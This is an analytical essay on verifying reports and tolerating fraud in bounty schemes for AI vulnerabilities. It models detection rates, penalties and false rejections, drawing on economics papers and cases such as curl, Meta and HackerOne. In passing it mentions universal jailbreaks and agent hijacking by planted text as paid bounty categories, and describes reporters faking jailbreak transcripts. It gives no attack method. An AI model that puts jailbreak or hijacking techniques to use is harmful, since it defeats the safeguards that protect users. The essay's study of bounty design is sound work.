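# Verification and fraud tolerance in bounty schemes for AI vulnerabilities

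## What does a bounty scheme buy, and what counts as fraud in it?

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who find a flaw in a product and report it to those responsible for the product. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) dates the practice to Netscape in 1995. Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run such programmes, and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd connect organisations with testers. The organiser (the company, project or public body that runs the scheme and pays) buys information about flaws and hopes to get it before an attacker does. The reporter (the outsider who sends a report and hopes for the money) usually knows more about the report than the organiser, who cannot tell a real flaw from an invented one until someone has spent time checking.

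The idea reached AI through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, in which Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that AI developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", because outsiders had little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems. They noted that organisers would have to decide, among other things, how to price findings by severity and how to evaluate submissions, and they warned about perverse incentives. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) repeated the proposal in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* and could by then point to a trial from that July, in which Twitter offered bounties for biases in its image-cropping algorithm.

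AI companies' first bounties covered ordinary software flaws. OpenAI excluded model safety from its first bounty in 2023, saying that safety issues are not discrete bugs with a direct fix (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). Anthropic ran an invite-only programme for model safety and then offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model past its safeguards across a wide range of questions. The maximum is now $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems. Its security bounty still pays more, with a base award of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding and bonuses that can raise the total to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

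### The life of a report

In January 2026 Rony K. Roy, an independent researcher, found what he thought was a minor authorisation bug in a platform that businesses use to manage Meta's Quest devices. He kept looking and found several flaws that an attacker could have chained to read customer support records, including private conversations. He told Meta, which fixed the problem in April and paid him $78,000. IBTimes UK's *Ethical Hacker Finds Meta Security Flaw That Could Reveal Support Records* relies largely on Roy's account, since Meta has not published its own.

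Roy searched for the flaw entirely at his own risk, since nobody would have paid him if he had found nothing. An organiser can reduce that risk a little, as Anthropic does by giving accepted testers free access to a model, but reporters could still lose their time. Writing the report also takes time, especially the proof of concept, which is the steps or code that let someone else trigger the flaw. OpenAI now multiplies the base award for high-quality reports. A reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the bug, so the company is in effect paying reporters to do part of the checking.

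The organiser also pays for triage, which means receiving, checking and sorting reports. How Meta handled Roy's report internally is not public, but the software company GitLab publishes its routine in *HackerOne Process*. Staff at HackerOne respond first and try to validate the flaw. GitLab's engineers usually trust that validation, but repeat it if the severity is unclear or the damage might be wider than the reporter thought. When a reporter supplies a web page that demonstrates the attack, the engineers build their own version in case the original hides something malicious. An engineer then scores the severity on a standard scale, suggests an award and passes the flaw to the team that owns the code. GitLab pays part of the bounty at this point for findings of medium or higher severity, and after 30 days it may pay an approved award even if no one has confirmed the fix.

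The fix takes engineering time, which the organiser also pays for, and users remain at risk until it is ready. In Roy's case that took from January to April, though he says Meta found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. The reporter also has to wait, and may end up in a dispute. In surveys and interviews with people who do this work, Akgul and colleagues found that unresponsive organisers and disputes over grading were the most substantial difficulties. One extreme complaint comes from a pseudonymous researcher who reported a flaw in the Injective blockchain. According to the researcher, whose account appears in Protos' *Whitehat hacker accuses Injective of ghosting after $500M bug disclosure*, the flaw exposed more than $500 million. The researcher says the team fixed it, went silent for three months, and then offered $50,000 against an advertised maximum of $500,000, but had not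 paid the $50,000. Injective had not replied to Protos when the article appeared.

### What the reporter knew

Most reports do not end like Roy's. On HackerOne, a closed report gets a label that can change the reporter's reputation score. HackerOne's *Report States* lists plus 7 for a resolved flaw, 0 for an "informative" report that needs no action, minus 5 for "not applicable" and minus 10 for spam. These labels describe what the triager found, but fraud depends on what the reporter knew, which no label records. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which a reviewer closed a submission as spam because it reused a demonstration that was already public. The reporter may have been cheating, or may not have checked whether the demonstration was public.

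It helps to sort reports more finely than the platforms do. Valid, duplicate and out-of-scope reports all involve no deception. A valid report, like Roy's, describes a real flaw that falls within the programme's rules. A duplicate describes a real flaw that the organiser already knows about. Its author may have done as much work as the first finder but usually gets nothing, although GitLab pays the difference when the later report shows a more serious impact. In an AI programme, this happens when two testers independently find the same jailbreak. An out-of-scope report is accurate but concerns something the organiser has not offered to pay for. Zheng and colleagues cite a real disclosure of a file path on a website that the programme did not cover, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that merely make a model use rude language.

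An honestly mistaken report is false, but its author checked and believes it. GitLab has received a number of reports that users can put HTML inside markdown text, which markdown permits. The reporters accurately described what they saw but wrongly concluded that it was a vulnerability. The AI equivalent might be a tester who gets a model to print what look like its confidential instructions, repeats the test several times, and never realises that the model made the text up.

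A careless report is an invalid one whose author did not check it and does not know whether it is true. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg, who founded the open-source tool curl, describes asking a reporter a follow-up question and getting back an answer pasted from an AI system. Such a reporter is hardly lying about the flaw, because they have no view about it. Stenberg closed curl's bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor reports, many of them AI-written. In its closing notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed people who "make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg's description supports a charge of carelessness rather than bad faith, but triagers will find the two hard to tell apart.

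A fraudulent report is one whose author knows that it is false or misrepresents the evidence. Fraud takes little skill with AI models. A reporter can edit a transcript, deleting the message in which they supplied the dangerous information themselves, so that the model appears to have volunteered it. They can also submit a lucky run. If an attack works once in fifty attempts, someone who tries it a hundred times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, and can send in that single transcript with the claim that the attack is reliable. The claim is a lie even though the transcript is genuine. A tester who tried the attack once, happened to succeed and reported it in good faith would send the same transcript. OpenAI requires that an attack in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent work at least half the time. That rule excludes both reports, but applying it takes repeated runs,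 which are one reason why flaws in AI models cost more to check.

Some fraud involves no false statement about the flaw. A developer could plant a bug and have a friend report it, and every technical test would confirm that the bug was real. Infosecurity Magazine's *HackerOne Insider Defrauded Customers* describes a different kind of insider case, from 2022. A HackerOne employee took flaws that other people had already disclosed, resubmitted them to customers through a sockpuppet account and collected several bounties. A customer's tip and the payment records exposed the employee, which testing the flaws would not have done.

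Honest testers will often hold several accounts on the product, because OpenAI's rules require any account a tester attacks to be the tester's own test account, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* notes. Several accounts on the bounty platform are more suspect, because a reporter can use them to shed a bad record or to claim twice for one flaw. Some wrongs also fall outside fraud in this sense. *CrowdStrike Links Bug Hunter to Malware Used to Find Security Flaws* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has linked a piece of malware to a self-described bounty hunter who allegedly used stolen developer access to look for reportable flaws. If the allegation is right, the offence was the break-in, and the reports themselves may have been accurate.

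### Two errors and a sum

Seven quantities are enough to state the organiser's problem.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | the reward for an accepted report |
| P | the penalty: what a reporter loses when the organiser finds a report false, such as a deposit or reputation |
| d | the detection rate: the probability that the check catches a false report |
| f | the false-rejection rate: the probability that the organiser turns down a valid report |
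| q | the reporter's own probability that the report is valid |
| V | the value of a valid report to the organiser, after the cost of the fix |
| C | the cost of triage per report |

The classes of report differ in q, the reporter's own probability that the flaw is real. Someone who invents a flaw has a q of zero. An honestly mistaken reporter has a high q but is wrong. A careless reporter could find out more with an hour's work but hasn't done it. The developer who planted a bug and HackerOne's insider both had a q of one, so measures that work by making people doubt their own reports will not deter people like them.

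A check can let a false report through to payment, with probability 1 − d, or reject a valid one, with probability f. Zheng and colleagues tested one cheap kind of check by giving GPT-5 the text of public HackerOne reports and asking it to sort valid from invalid. On their test set, it caught about 28 per cent of the invalid reports (d ≈ 0.28) and wrongly rejected about 9 per cent of the valid ones (f ≈ 0.09), assuming the human reviewers' decisions were correct. The model could read the reports but could not test the claims in them. Newer models may well do better.

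The harm done by such error rates depends on how many of the submitted reports are valid. Only 14 per cent of the reports in that collection were invalid, and 88 per cent of those GPT-5 accepted were valid. At curl, fewer than one report in twenty was valid from 2025 on. If the same error rates held there, GPT-5 would accept about 46 valid reports and 689 invalid ones out of 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid.

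False rejections are harder to count, because a rejected reporter may go away. GitLab's engineers discover some of theirs when a second person reports a flaw whose original report was wrongly closed. They then reopen that report and pay the second reporter a thank-you award. Some reporters may also be wrongly rejected more often than others. Zheng and colleagues compared similar reports with different outcomes and found that reviewers tended to favour reporters with high reputations in borderline cases.

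In words, the organiser wants the value of all the valid reports it could have had, less the value of those that reporters never sent or that it wrongly rejected, less rewards for valid reports, payments to false ones and the cost of triage. Suppose reporters could send N valid reports and do send n, along with m false ones, and that T reports arrive in all, counting duplicates and out-of-scope reports. Treating every valid report as equally valuable, the sum is:

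NV − (N − n)V − fnV − (1 − f)nR − (1 − d)mR − TC

The formula has no term for penalties because a reporter's loss of reputation brings the organiser no money. A forfeited deposit would bring in money, so it would need its own term.

In an invented example, 12 valid reports are possible and the organiser receives 10 of them, along with 40 false reports and 10 that are duplicates or out of scope. Each valid report is worth $20,000 (V), the reward is $5,000 (R) and triage costs $300 per report (C). The organiser accepts 90% of valid reports (d = 0.9) and 10% of false ones (f = 0.1). The possible value is $240,000, but the organiser loses $40,000 of that to reports never sent and $20,000 to valid reports wrongly rejected. It pays $45,000 for valid reports, $20,000 for false ones and $18,000 for triage, and comes out $97,000 ahead.

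For society as a whole, a reward moves money from the organiser to the reporter, so their combined wealth doesn't change. This is true even when the reporter is a cheat. Society loses only the time and effort spent on the scheme, including the reporters' own, which the organiser doesn't count.

Now suppose a stricter check would catch every false report but raise C to $500. With the same 60 reports, triage costs $12,000 more, but the organiser no longer loses $20,000 to false reports, so it gains $8,000 and should adopt the check. On these figures, society would be better off tolerating the fraud, because the check costs $12,000 and only changes who holds the $20,000.

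That conclusion assumes that the same reports would arrive under the stricter check. If the check deterred all 40 false reports, only 20 reports would need triage, and the total cost would be $10,000 instead of $18,000. Society would gain too, even without counting the time the 40 authors would save. The benefit to society of a stricter check therefore comes almost entirely from deterring false reports rather than from recovering money.

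Society's interests differ from the organiser's in two further ways, which have opposite effects on how strict the check should be. First, a flaw can harm users far more than the organiser, as it would have at Injective if the researcher's figures are right. V then understates what society loses when a valid report is lost, and society may want doubtful reports accepted more readily than the organiser would, even if more fraud gets through. Second, Brundage and colleagues wanted bounties partly to let outsiders test what developers claim about their systems. When people rely on a bounty's results for that purpose, a false report that passes the check misleads them too, and the organiser's accounts don't include that harm.

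## What would it take to deter every false report?

Someone thinking of inventing a flaw can work out roughly what the invention is worth. With probability 1 − d the check misses it and the organiser pays R. With probability d the check catches it and the fraudster loses P. Making the report up also takes time and tools whether or not it succeeds, and k stands for that fabrication cost. A fraudster who cares only about average profit stays out when

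(1 − d)R − dP ≤ k

which means that the detection rate d has to be at least (R − k)/(R + P). If fabrication costs nothing, that becomes R/(R + P).

If the reward is $10,000, k is zero and there is no penalty, the organiser has to catch 100 per cent of false reports to deter them all. A $100 penalty lowers that requirement only to 99.0 per cent, while a $2,500 penalty lowers it to 80 per cent. If the penalty is $100 and the organiser catches 98 per cent, just short of the requirement, each false report still earns $102 on average. Someone who can send a hundred of them before the organiser bans them expects to make about $10,000.

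The detection rate needed also rises with the reward. With the penalty still at $2,500, it is 29 per cent for a $1,000 reward and 93 per cent for a $35,000 reward, Anthropic's current maximum for a universal jailbreak. An organiser with limited time should therefore check the reports that claim the largest rewards most carefully.

The same formula covers people who exaggerate a real flaw. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, studies claimants who all have a certified basic claim, though some are entitled to more. An audit cuts an exaggerator back to the basic amount and adds a sanction. If the other claimants are honest, the audit probability needed to deter exaggeration is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the sanction. In a bounty scheme, the gain is the difference in payment between two severity grades. A reporter who could get $5,000 for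 an accurate description and $10,000 for an inflated one stands to gain $5,000, so with a $2,500 penalty, a detection rate of 67 per cent is enough.

### When the organiser only declines to pay

If a false report that is caught simply earns nothing, P is zero and the required detection rate is 1 − k/R. The scheme then relies entirely on fabrication being expensive. If a convincing fake takes $2,000 worth of somebody's time, an organiser offering $10,000 can deter it by catching 80 per cent of fakes. If an AI tool can write an equally convincing fake for $5, the organiser has to catch 99.95 per cent. AI tools push k towards zero, so checks that used to deter false reports can stop doing so even if they still catch the same share of them.

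An organiser can try to raise k again by demanding more evidence, but honest reporters must supply it too. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) analyse this problem in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, where people claim shares of an estate that is too small to pay everyone. Claimants pay to support the true part of a claim, and at least as much per dollar to support any false part. They report truthfully only if proving an extra dollar of true claim costs no more than the least it could bring in, and supporting an extra dollar of false claim costs at least the most it could bring in. The court must therefore deter the most profitable lie possible. If tougher evidence rules also make honest proof more expensive, honest claimants bear that expense in every case. Demanding evidence for a bounty therefore helps only if the evidence is much easier to produce for someone who has really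 found a flaw. A working proof of concept usually meets that condition, but a longer written explanation probably no longer does.

### Checking rarely and punishing hard

Raising the penalty looks like a much cheaper way to deter fraud than checking more reports. The classic argument comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker counts three losses from crime: the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Suppose offenders respond only to the expected punishment, which is the probability of conviction multiplied by the severity of the sentence. If the state halves the probability and doubles the sentence, the number of offences stays the same but the police and courts cost less. Repeating this step leads to a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous punishment. The case is even stronger if offenders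 dislike risk, because the gamble itself deters some of them.

With the $10,000 reward, a penalty of $90,000 would lower the required detection rate to 10 per cent, and a penalty of $990,000 would lower it to 1 per cent. If a check costs $300 and is always accurate, the 1 per cent rate would let the organiser check ten reports in a thousand for $3,000, instead of all of them for $300,000.

Becker gives reasons to stop well short of this. Offenders may enjoy risk, in which case a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a proportionally harsher sentence, and he thought American data on serious crime supported this. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the sentence is very severe. Triagers would probably do the same. A triager who knows that the label "false" will cost somebody $990,000 will avoid it in doubtful cases, and the detection rate will fall.

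A penalty also works only on people who can pay it. Becker prefers fines to prison because prison uses up money that a fine would only transfer, but he cites a study in which about half of those convicted of minor offences could not pay. A bounty organiser can't imprison them instead, as the state can. If a reporter has only $200 to lose, P is $200 whatever penalty the rules set, and the organiser must catch 98 per cent of false reports. An anonymous reporter who can open a new account may have only the old account's reputation to lose. Requiring a deposit lets the organiser collect the penalty, but only up to the amount that honest reporters can afford to stake.

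The law also limits penalties, since courts in many countries will not enforce a contractual penalty far out of proportion to the interest it protects. In *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, Ferraioli and Ventre (2018) allow for faulty checks and show that the designer can trade the detection rate against the size of the fine. With high enough fines, the expected number of people to check need not grow with the number of participants, but they doubt that anyone could enforce such fines. Their result also requires some chance of catching each liar. If no check can expose a particular kind of false report, d is zero and raising the penalty does nothing to deter it.

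Finally, checks make mistakes, so a heavy penalty will sometimes fall on someone whose report was valid. A higher penalty need not raise an honest reporter's average loss, however, because the organiser can check fewer reports. Suppose the organiser pays every report it doesn't check, and that a check catches 90 per cent of the false reports it examines but wrongly condemns 10 per cent of the valid ones. With a $2,500 penalty, the organiser must check 89 per cent of reports to deter false ones. An honest reporter then has an 8.9 per cent chance of losing the reward and paying the penalty, which would leave them $12,500 worse off, so the average loss is about $1,111. With a $990,000 penalty, the organiser need check only 1.1 per cent of reports. The honest reporter then has about one chance in 900 of ending up $1,000,000 worse off, and the average loss is again about $1,111.

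The rarer checks exactly offset the larger penalty, so a reporter indifferent to risk would not mind which scheme the organiser chose. But very few people are indifferent to a one-in-900 chance of ruin, especially for a $10,000 reward. The scheme with the larger penalty also raises a fairness concern, because it would ruin one in every 900 people who sent a valid report.

### Four models in which nobody lies

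Becker takes the reward for crime as given. In a separate line of work, economists study how to design payments and checks together when one party knows something that the other has to pay to find out. Four of their papers serve as benchmarks, and everybody tells the truth in the best scheme in each paper.

The first is *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). A firm borrows money for a project, and only the firm sees how much the project earns. An audit would show the lender the exact figure, at a cost to the firm. The firm and the lender agree in advance when an audit will happen and how much the firm will pay in each case. If audits cannot be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm repays a fixed sum without an audit, unless it reports earning too little to pay, in which case an audit always follows.

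Lying gains the firm nothing under this contract. A successful firm owes the same fixed sum however much it earns, so it has no reason to misstate its earnings. If it pretended to have failed, the audit would reveal its true earnings, and it would owe the fixed sum plus the cost of the audit. A firm that really has failed wants the audit because it then pays less in total. Audits go only to claims that would save the firm money. The equivalent in a bounty scheme is to check reports that ask for payment, and to check claims of critical severity more thoroughly than claims of low severity.

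Townsend then uses a project with only two possible outcomes to show that random audits can do better. If the contract takes everything from a firm caught lying by an audit, the lender can leave some claims of failure unaudited and the firm will still tell the truth. The saving makes at least one of them better off. If losing everything is bad enough, the probability of an audit can fall almost to zero, which matches Becker's conclusion. Townsend regarded this as a major criticism of his own debt contract.

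*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies random audits. Someone like a tax collector wants to take money from a person whose wealth is hidden, and both care only about their average gains. The person reports their wealth and makes a payment, and the collector may then audit. Reporting less wealth lowers the payment but makes an audit more likely, and the collector sets the audit probabilities so that people never gain on average by pretending to be poor. People also get a rebate after an audit, but Border and Sobel assume the collector cannot hand over more than it has taken.

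A bounty could copy the rebate by paying more for reports that pass a full check. Suppose the organiser pays $5,000 for a report it accepts without the full check and $12,500 for one that passes. If the penalty is still $2,500 and the check never errs, the organiser has to check only 67 per cent of reports, down from 80 per cent, because an unchecked lie earns half as much as before. An honest reporter still receives $10,000 on average, but the reward is less certain.

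Mookherjee and Png reached similar conclusions in 1989 for a reporter who dislikes risk, such as someone who states their income to an insurer or a tax authority. Their best scheme also audits at random. Someone found honest in an audit ends up better off than if they had not been audited, while a liar risks a severe loss.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider the problem without money. Several people want the same object, and each reports how much the giver would benefit from letting them have it. The giver can check any report at a cost. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) summarises the best scheme as follows. The giver names a favoured person in advance, who receives the object unless somebody else claims a value above a set threshold. In that case, the object goes to whoever has the highest value after subtracting the cost of the check.

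*Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (Chen, Hu and Yang, 2022) works through the case of a single applicant. Suppose a grant to this applicant is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the funder, the money would be worth 60 elsewhere, and a check costs 10. The funder should reject every claim below 70, check every claim of 70 or more, and pay those that turn out to be true. A weak applicant gains nothing by exaggerating, because the claim will fail the check. If the money were worth only 30 elsewhere, the funder would do best to pay without checking, gaining 20 on average instead of 18 with checks, and no applicant would gain from lying.

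Random checks would not be enough for the funder in the first case. It can punish a liar only by withholding the grant, which a weak applicant would not have received by telling the truth, so any chance of escaping the check would make lying worthwhile. A bounty with no penalty requires a detection rate of 100 per cent for the same reason. Random checks are enough in Townsend's two-outcome example, in Border and Sobel, and in Mookherjee and Png, because a liar in each has something more to lose.

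The organiser may also have to randomise checks jointly across reporters. In Ertemel's example, two people share a fixed sum, as reporters might share a prize pool. Each has a basic claim of 1 and could falsely claim 3, the pool is 4 and the sanction is 1. Auditing each person independently with a probability of one half fails if both lie, because a liar who escapes while the other is caught also takes the other's share. Lying then pays 1.25 on average, against 1 for honesty. If the organiser instead tosses a single coin to decide whether to audit both or neither, the average payoff from lying falls to 1, the same as for honesty.

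### What the no-lying results need

These results depend on accurate checks, an organiser that keeps to its announced checking policy, penalties large enough to deter false reports given how much checking the organiser can afford, and reporters who respond to expected payoff.

Erlanson and Kleiner point out that if everyone tells the truth, nobody is ever penalised for lying, so the organiser loses nothing by threatening the worst penalty available. That holds only if checks are accurate enough never to condemn an honest report. A weak check may also fail to deter fraud even if the organiser uses it on every report. A $2,500 penalty, for example, requires the organiser to catch 80 per cent of false reports, which is impossible with a check that catches only 70 per cent of those it examines. At GPT-5's 28 per cent in the test by Zheng and colleagues, an organiser relying on GPT-5 alone would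 need a penalty of nearly $26,000 to protect a $10,000 reward, assuming the model did equally well against deliberate fakes.

Committing to checks is hard in a scheme that deters all fraud, because every check confirms a true report and so looks like a waste of money. An organiser that stops checking will soon receive false reports again, and reporters who expect it to stop can submit them before it does. Bounties are partly protected from this problem because engineers have to reproduce most flaws before they can fix them. But engineers are more likely to skip work that only fraud makes necessary, such as running a jailbreak another fifty times or finding out who wrote the faulty code.

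Some reporters will miscalculate the average payoff or not care about it. With a $100 penalty and a detection rate of 99 per cent, a false report is much like a lottery ticket that costs about $100 and has a 1 per cent chance of winning $10,000. Such a ticket breaks even on average, and many people buy real lottery tickets with worse average returns.

Honest mistakes are a more basic obstacle. Two people may each be 90 per cent sure of what they have found when only one of them is right. When deciding whether to report, they face the same rewards and penalties and, as far as either can tell, the same risks. If they are otherwise alike, any penalty heavy enough to deter the mistaken one will also deter the other, and the organiser will lose a valid report.

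## When is it cheaper to leave some fraud undetected?

Catching enough false reports to deter all of them can cost more than the fraud itself. In that case, the organiser can increase checking until an extra dollar spent on it saves only one dollar of loss. Beyond that point, extra checking costs more than it saves, so the organiser does better to accept paying for the remaining false reports.

Take an invented example in which one false report arrives for every valid one, and the organiser loses the $10,000 reward on each false report it pays. There is no penalty. Each unit of checking effort costs $200 per report, and e units let a share exp(−e) of false reports slip through, so every extra unit stops about 63 per cent of the false reports that would still have got past. The organiser can't tell which reports are false until it has checked them, so it spends 200e on both reports in each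 pair. Its cost per valid report, leaving aside the reward for the valid report itself, is

400e + 10,000 exp(−e)

| Effort per report (e) | Share of false reports paid | Checking | Lost to false reports | Total per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 37% | $400 | $3,679 | $4,079 |
| 2 | 14% | $800 | $1,353 | $2,153 |
| 3 | 5% | $1,200 | $498 | $1,698 |
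| 3.22 | 4% | $1,288 | $400 | $1,688 |
| 4 | 1.8% | $1,600 | $183 | $1,783 |
| 4.61 | 1% | $1,842 | $100 | $1,942 |

The total cost per valid report is lowest, at about $1,688, when the organiser lets 4 per cent of false reports through. Cutting that share to 1 per cent would save $300 in rewards but add about $555 in checking, raising the total to about $1,942.

If there are m false reports for every valid one, the best share of false reports to let through is 0.02 × (1 + m)/m. With one false report for every ten valid ones, the organiser should let 22 per cent of the false reports through, because nearly all the reports it checked would be valid. With nineteen false reports for every valid one, roughly curl's proportion, the best share is 2.1 per cent. The share also falls as the reward rises. With equal numbers of false and valid reports, it drops from 4 per cent to 1.1 per cent if the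 reward is raised to $35,000.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) derive a rule for a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants on several items and can audit each item at a different rate. The firm should raise the audit rate on an item until the benefit of deterring more fakers equals the cost of the extra audits plus any harm to honest applicants. The next audit should therefore go to the item where a small increase in the audit rate brings the most benefit from deterrence, which may not be the item that allows the biggest lies. In a bounty, the largest rewards need the highest detection rate, but an organiser with little money may still gain more by checking a large group of $1,000 reports if slightly more checking would deter many of the people faking them.

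### What a penalty changes

The 4 per cent figure assumes that the same number of false reports arrives however hard the organiser checks. That is reasonable when false reports are free to make and carry no penalty, because any chance of payment then makes one worth sending. If the organiser can collect a penalty P for each false report it catches, and the reward is R, fraudsters who care about their average profit stay away once the share of false reports that go undetected falls to P/(R + P).

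With a $100 penalty, a check deters fraud only if it would miss no more than 0.99 per cent of false reports. The organiser has to spend $923 on each report, up from $644 without a penalty, but receives only valid reports and pays no rewards to fraudsters, so the total is $923 per valid report instead of $1,688. With a $2,500 penalty, a check that would miss 20 per cent of false reports is enough to deter fraud, and the total falls to $322. Tolerating fraud is therefore no longer the best policy, even if the organiser keeps the forfeited penalties, because fraudsters take part only when they expect to profit at the organiser's expense.

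On these assumptions, a penalty of only $2.17 is enough to make full deterrence cheaper than tolerance. This is a reason to doubt the assumptions, because the organiser would have to catch 99.98 per cent of false reports to deter fraud with so small a penalty. The formula exp(−e) implies that enough effort can achieve any detection rate below 100 per cent, but real checks usually have a lower limit. If 2 per cent of false reports would pass any check, a $100 penalty is insufficient however much effort the organiser makes, and the penalty must be at least $204.

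Full deterrence also requires the organiser to keep its promise to check even when every report it receives is true. It is only worth the cost if there are enough would-be fraudsters to deter. With only three for every hundred valid reports, paying everybody without any check would cost $300 per valid report, less than the $322 for full deterrence. But more fraudsters would probably appear once the organiser was known to pay without checking.

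The reversal depends mainly on every false reporter responding to incentives. Some won't, including people who honestly believe their reports, people who never think about the odds and people with nothing to lose. Suppose half of the false reporters in the example ignore the $2,500 penalty. The organiser then receives three reports for every two valid ones, and its best policy is to let 6 per cent of the false reports through, at a total cost of $1,144 per valid report. That check is more than strict enough to deter the other half, so the organiser tolerates only false reports that no penalty would have stopped.

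With a $100 penalty, the organiser has to check every report very strictly to deter the false reporters who respond to it. If more than about three-quarters of false reporters ignore the penalty, this costs more than returning to the original scheme and letting 4 per cent of all false reports through, not counting income from forfeited penalties.

Reporters also differ in how much they can lose. An established researcher may have years of reputation at stake, and a new account almost nothing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse a firm that has to apply one detection rate d to everyone. In a bounty with free fabrication, a person who would lose R + P by being caught stays honest if d(R + P) is at least R. Raising d therefore deters the people with most to lose first. When the best rate lies strictly between no further deterrence and full deterrence, it satisfies

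v · h(R/d) · R/d² = a

where v is the value of deterring one faker, h(x) is the density of would-be fakers who would lose x if caught, and a is the cost of raising the detection rate by one unit. The left side is the value of the people whom slightly stricter checks would deter, so this is the marginal rule again. The firm deters everyone above a certain level of potential loss and tolerates the rest. Some fraud remains at the optimum even though the checks are working as intended.

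### Honest reporters who stop looking

An organiser can check a report more strictly by running more tests or by demanding more proof from the reporter. Running a disputed attack another fifty times will usually make the organiser less likely either to accept a false report or to reject a valid one. Demanding more proof will catch more false reports but may also cause the organiser to reject more valid ones. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an account by the security company GitGuardian of reports about private keys that had really leaked. Triagers closed the reports as "informative", which earns no bounty, because they wanted proof of exploitation that nobody could have produced without carrying out an attack.

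False rejections affect whether people decide to look for flaws. Suppose a reporter expects to spend $8,500 worth of time, including searches that turn up nothing, to find a flaw that pays $10,000. The margin is $1,500, so with no penalty for rejected reports, the reporter quits once the false-rejection rate f exceeds 15 per cent. With a $2,500 penalty, each false rejection costs the reporter $12,500, and the limit falls to 12 per cent.

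The organiser may not notice the damage from a rule change straight away. Someone who has already found a flaw can't recover the $8,500 already spent, so even with a $2,500 penalty it pays to submit the report unless the chance of wrongful rejection is above 80 per cent. Reports already in progress therefore keep arriving, and the damage appears later, when people don't begin their next search.

Whether an organiser can deter fraud without losing this reporter depends on how well the check separates valid reports from false ones. Suppose it wrongly rejects valid reports at a fraction α of the rate at which it catches false ones, so that f = αd. Deterring all fraud with k = 0 requires d = R/(R + P). An honest reporter then loses, on average,

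αd(R + P) = αR

The penalty cancels out, as in the earlier comparison, where penalties of $2,500 and $990,000 each cost an honest reporter about $1,111 on average. If indifferent to risk, the reporter with a $1,500 margin stays only if α is at most 0.15. The check in that comparison is within this limit, with an α of about 0.11. GPT-5, as tested by Zheng and colleagues, is far above it, with an α of about 0.32 and an average loss of about $3,200.

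In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, qualified applicants spend nothing to become qualified, so fakers always give up before honest applicants do. As long as deterrence gains enough to justify auditing at all, the firm's decisions are most accurate at the lowest audit rate that deters every faker. Auditing more than that only flags honest applicants, and auditing much more makes them stop applying. In a bounty, people have to search before they have anything to report, so honest reporters may give up before fakers do. If α is 0.2, this reporter will quit before the checks are strict enough to deter fraud, and the organiser has to raise the reward, find a better check or accept some fraud.

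Losing the reporter is likely to be the more expensive mistake. If a valid report is worth $20,000 to the organiser, the organiser loses a net $10,000 whenever a $10,000 reward fails to attract one. In the example without a penalty, reducing the share of fraud paid from 4 to 1 per cent saved $300 per valid report. A stricter check that drove away 3 per cent of valid reports would cancel that saving, even before counting the cost of the extra checking.

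### A fixed number of audits

So far the organiser could buy as much checking as it wanted, but a project may have only two engineers, who can fully check ten reports a week between them. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study both situations for a large population of people who claim payments. Each person has a type, and higher types are entitled to more money. The organiser announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim. An audit always exposes a lie, and a liar who is caught has to pay at least as much as the false claim brought in. A policy may allow several stable patterns of honesty and lying, and Das and colleagues judge it by the one that is worst for the organiser.

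A false claim is worth the same to anyone who makes it, because the payment and the penalty depend only on the claim. People entitled to little have the most to gain from lying, so those below some cut-off make the most profitable false claim and those above it tell the truth. For each combination of a cut-off and a most profitable false claim, the organiser needs to consider only two sets of audit rates. With m types of claimant, an algorithm can get as close as desired to the best policy in a number of steps proportional to m².

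The policy can only be close to the best because a best policy may not exist. In the paper's two-type example, half the population is entitled to 1 and half to 2, an audit costs 1, and a person caught falsely claiming 2 pays 4. The lower type gains by lying if the organiser audits fewer than a quarter of the high claims. At exactly a quarter, lying and honesty are equally attractive, and in the worst case all of the lower type lie, which gives the organiser a payoff of 0.25. Just above a quarter, everyone is honest and the payoff jumps to almost 1.875. The payoff keeps rising as the audit rate falls towards a quarter but drops when it gets there, so no rate is the best one.

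A bounty organiser that doesn't know its detection rate exactly should pay a little more to leave some margin. In the earlier example with a $2,500 penalty, aiming to miss 19 per cent of false reports instead of 20 raises the cost per valid report from $322 to $332. If the check turned out to miss 21 per cent, all the fraudsters would come back and the total would be about $2,724, or $749 if the organiser kept the forfeited penalties.

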